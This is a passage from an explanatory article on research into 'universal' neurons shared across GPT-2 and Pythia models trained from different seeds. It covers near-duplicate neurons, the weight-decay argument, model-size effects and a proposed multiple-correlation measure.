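- Dropout, which randomly removes values during training, may encourage backups. In these models, however, it acts on the output of the MLP layer and not on individual neurons.
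- Some duplicates may be left over from earlier in training and no longer useful.
- The neurons may agree only on common features and respond to different rare ones.
- Each neuron may compute the same feature with its own errors, so that their combined output is more accurate.

The argument from weight decay is weaker than it seems. Replacing one neuron with two that have the same input weights and half the output weights halves the total penalty on the output weights but doubles the penalty on the input weights. A ReLU neuron's contribution stays the same if its input weights and bias are scaled up and its output weights are scaled down by the same factor. If $c$ is the product of the lengths of the two weight vectors, the lowest possible penalty is therefore $2c$. Each of the two replacement neurons has a lowest penalty of $c$, so the total is the same. The GELU behaves much like a ReLU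 for large inputs, so any saving with a GELU should be small.

Gurnee and colleagues then compared the neurons' weights within each model. Universal neurons had more similar weights than other neurons, but very few were exact copies. The researchers take this as support for the last two explanations in the list, since neurons with different rare features or different errors would need somewhat different weights. If the fourth explanation is right, some neurons that look universal are polysemantic, and their correlation is high because the common feature accounts for most of their variance.

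Grouping near-duplicate neurons before counting would show how many distinct functions the seeds share, but the count would depend on a second arbitrary cutoff for how similar two neurons must be to be grouped together.

### Why small GPT-2 has a larger share than medium

Near-duplicates may also help explain why small GPT-2 has a larger share of universal neurons than medium GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues found more redundancy in the small model's weights than in those of medium GPT-2 or Pythia-160M. If the small model has more near-duplicates of the same universal neurons, its share would be higher even if its seeds had no more functions in common. The study doesn't give the number of distinct groups in each model, so the size of this effect is unknown.

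Gurnee's team suggests that larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons. This would fit an earlier finding by OpenAI researchers that fewer neurons in larger models have good explanations in ordinary language, and a more recent comparison by Dravid and colleagues in which the shared fraction fell as models got larger. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the share is also low in Pythia-160M.

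The threefold difference in share may also reflect a modest difference in correlation, because few neurons are far above the cutoff. In the data from Nandan and colleagues, the share falls by a factor of 2.4 when the cutoff rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If it keeps falling at that rate, lowering every neuron's excess correlation by about 0.14 would reduce small GPT-2's share of 4.16 percent to medium GPT-2's 1.23 percent. Lower best matches, higher baselines or both could cause such a shift.

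To isolate the effect of size, researchers would need models of several sizes that share a training recipe, with several seeds for each size. The Pythia models that de Varda's team compared over training meet these requirements at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Measuring the excess correlation of their MLP neurons would show whether the share falls steadily with size or whether small GPT-2 is an exception.

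### What the neurons below the cutoff may still share

Networks can resemble one another in several ways, and the excess correlation measures only one of them. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four:

- **Functional universality** means that the networks produce the same outputs, such as the same predictions for the next token.
- **Algorithmic universality** means that they reach those outputs by the same steps, for example by sorting a list in the same way.
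- **Representational universality** means that they hold the same information, such as each token's position in the text.
- **Implementation universality** means that individual components, such as neurons, perform the same specialised computations.

When 95 percent or more of neurons fail the cutoff, few individual neurons have close counterparts in other networks by this standard. The rest may still carry information that other networks share. Fitting a rotation between two networks trained from different seeds can reveal shared structure that no pair of individual neurons shows. Gurnee and colleagues cite studies, mostly of image models, in which separately trained networks learned similar low-dimensional subspaces with different axes, or in which a linear map joined part of one network to part of another with little loss. Other studies found very low similarity, so the evidence on how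 much networks share is mixed.

The multiple correlation $R_i$ between a neuron and a whole layer of the other network would answer the question more directly. A neuron with a best match of 0.45 and an $R_i$ of 0.95 carries information that the other network also has but divides differently among its neurons. If $R_i$ is also about 0.45, most of the neuron's activity has no linear counterpart in that layer. Both kinds of neuron fail the cutoff, so the published percentages don't distinguish them.

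Calculating $R_i$ requires only one more set of running sums, for the products between neurons in the same layer of the comparison model. In medium GPT-2, this adds a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers per layer, far smaller than the table the best-match search already uses. $R_i$ would not detect nonlinear relations, but it would distinguish neurons that the other network lacks from neurons whose activity it spreads across several of its own.

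The small share limits how many descriptions of individual neurons carry over to another model. Someone who had labelled every neuron in one GPT-2 medium model could expect only a few percent of them to have close counterparts, at a cutoff of 0.5, in a model trained from a second seed. They would need another way to transfer the remaining labels.
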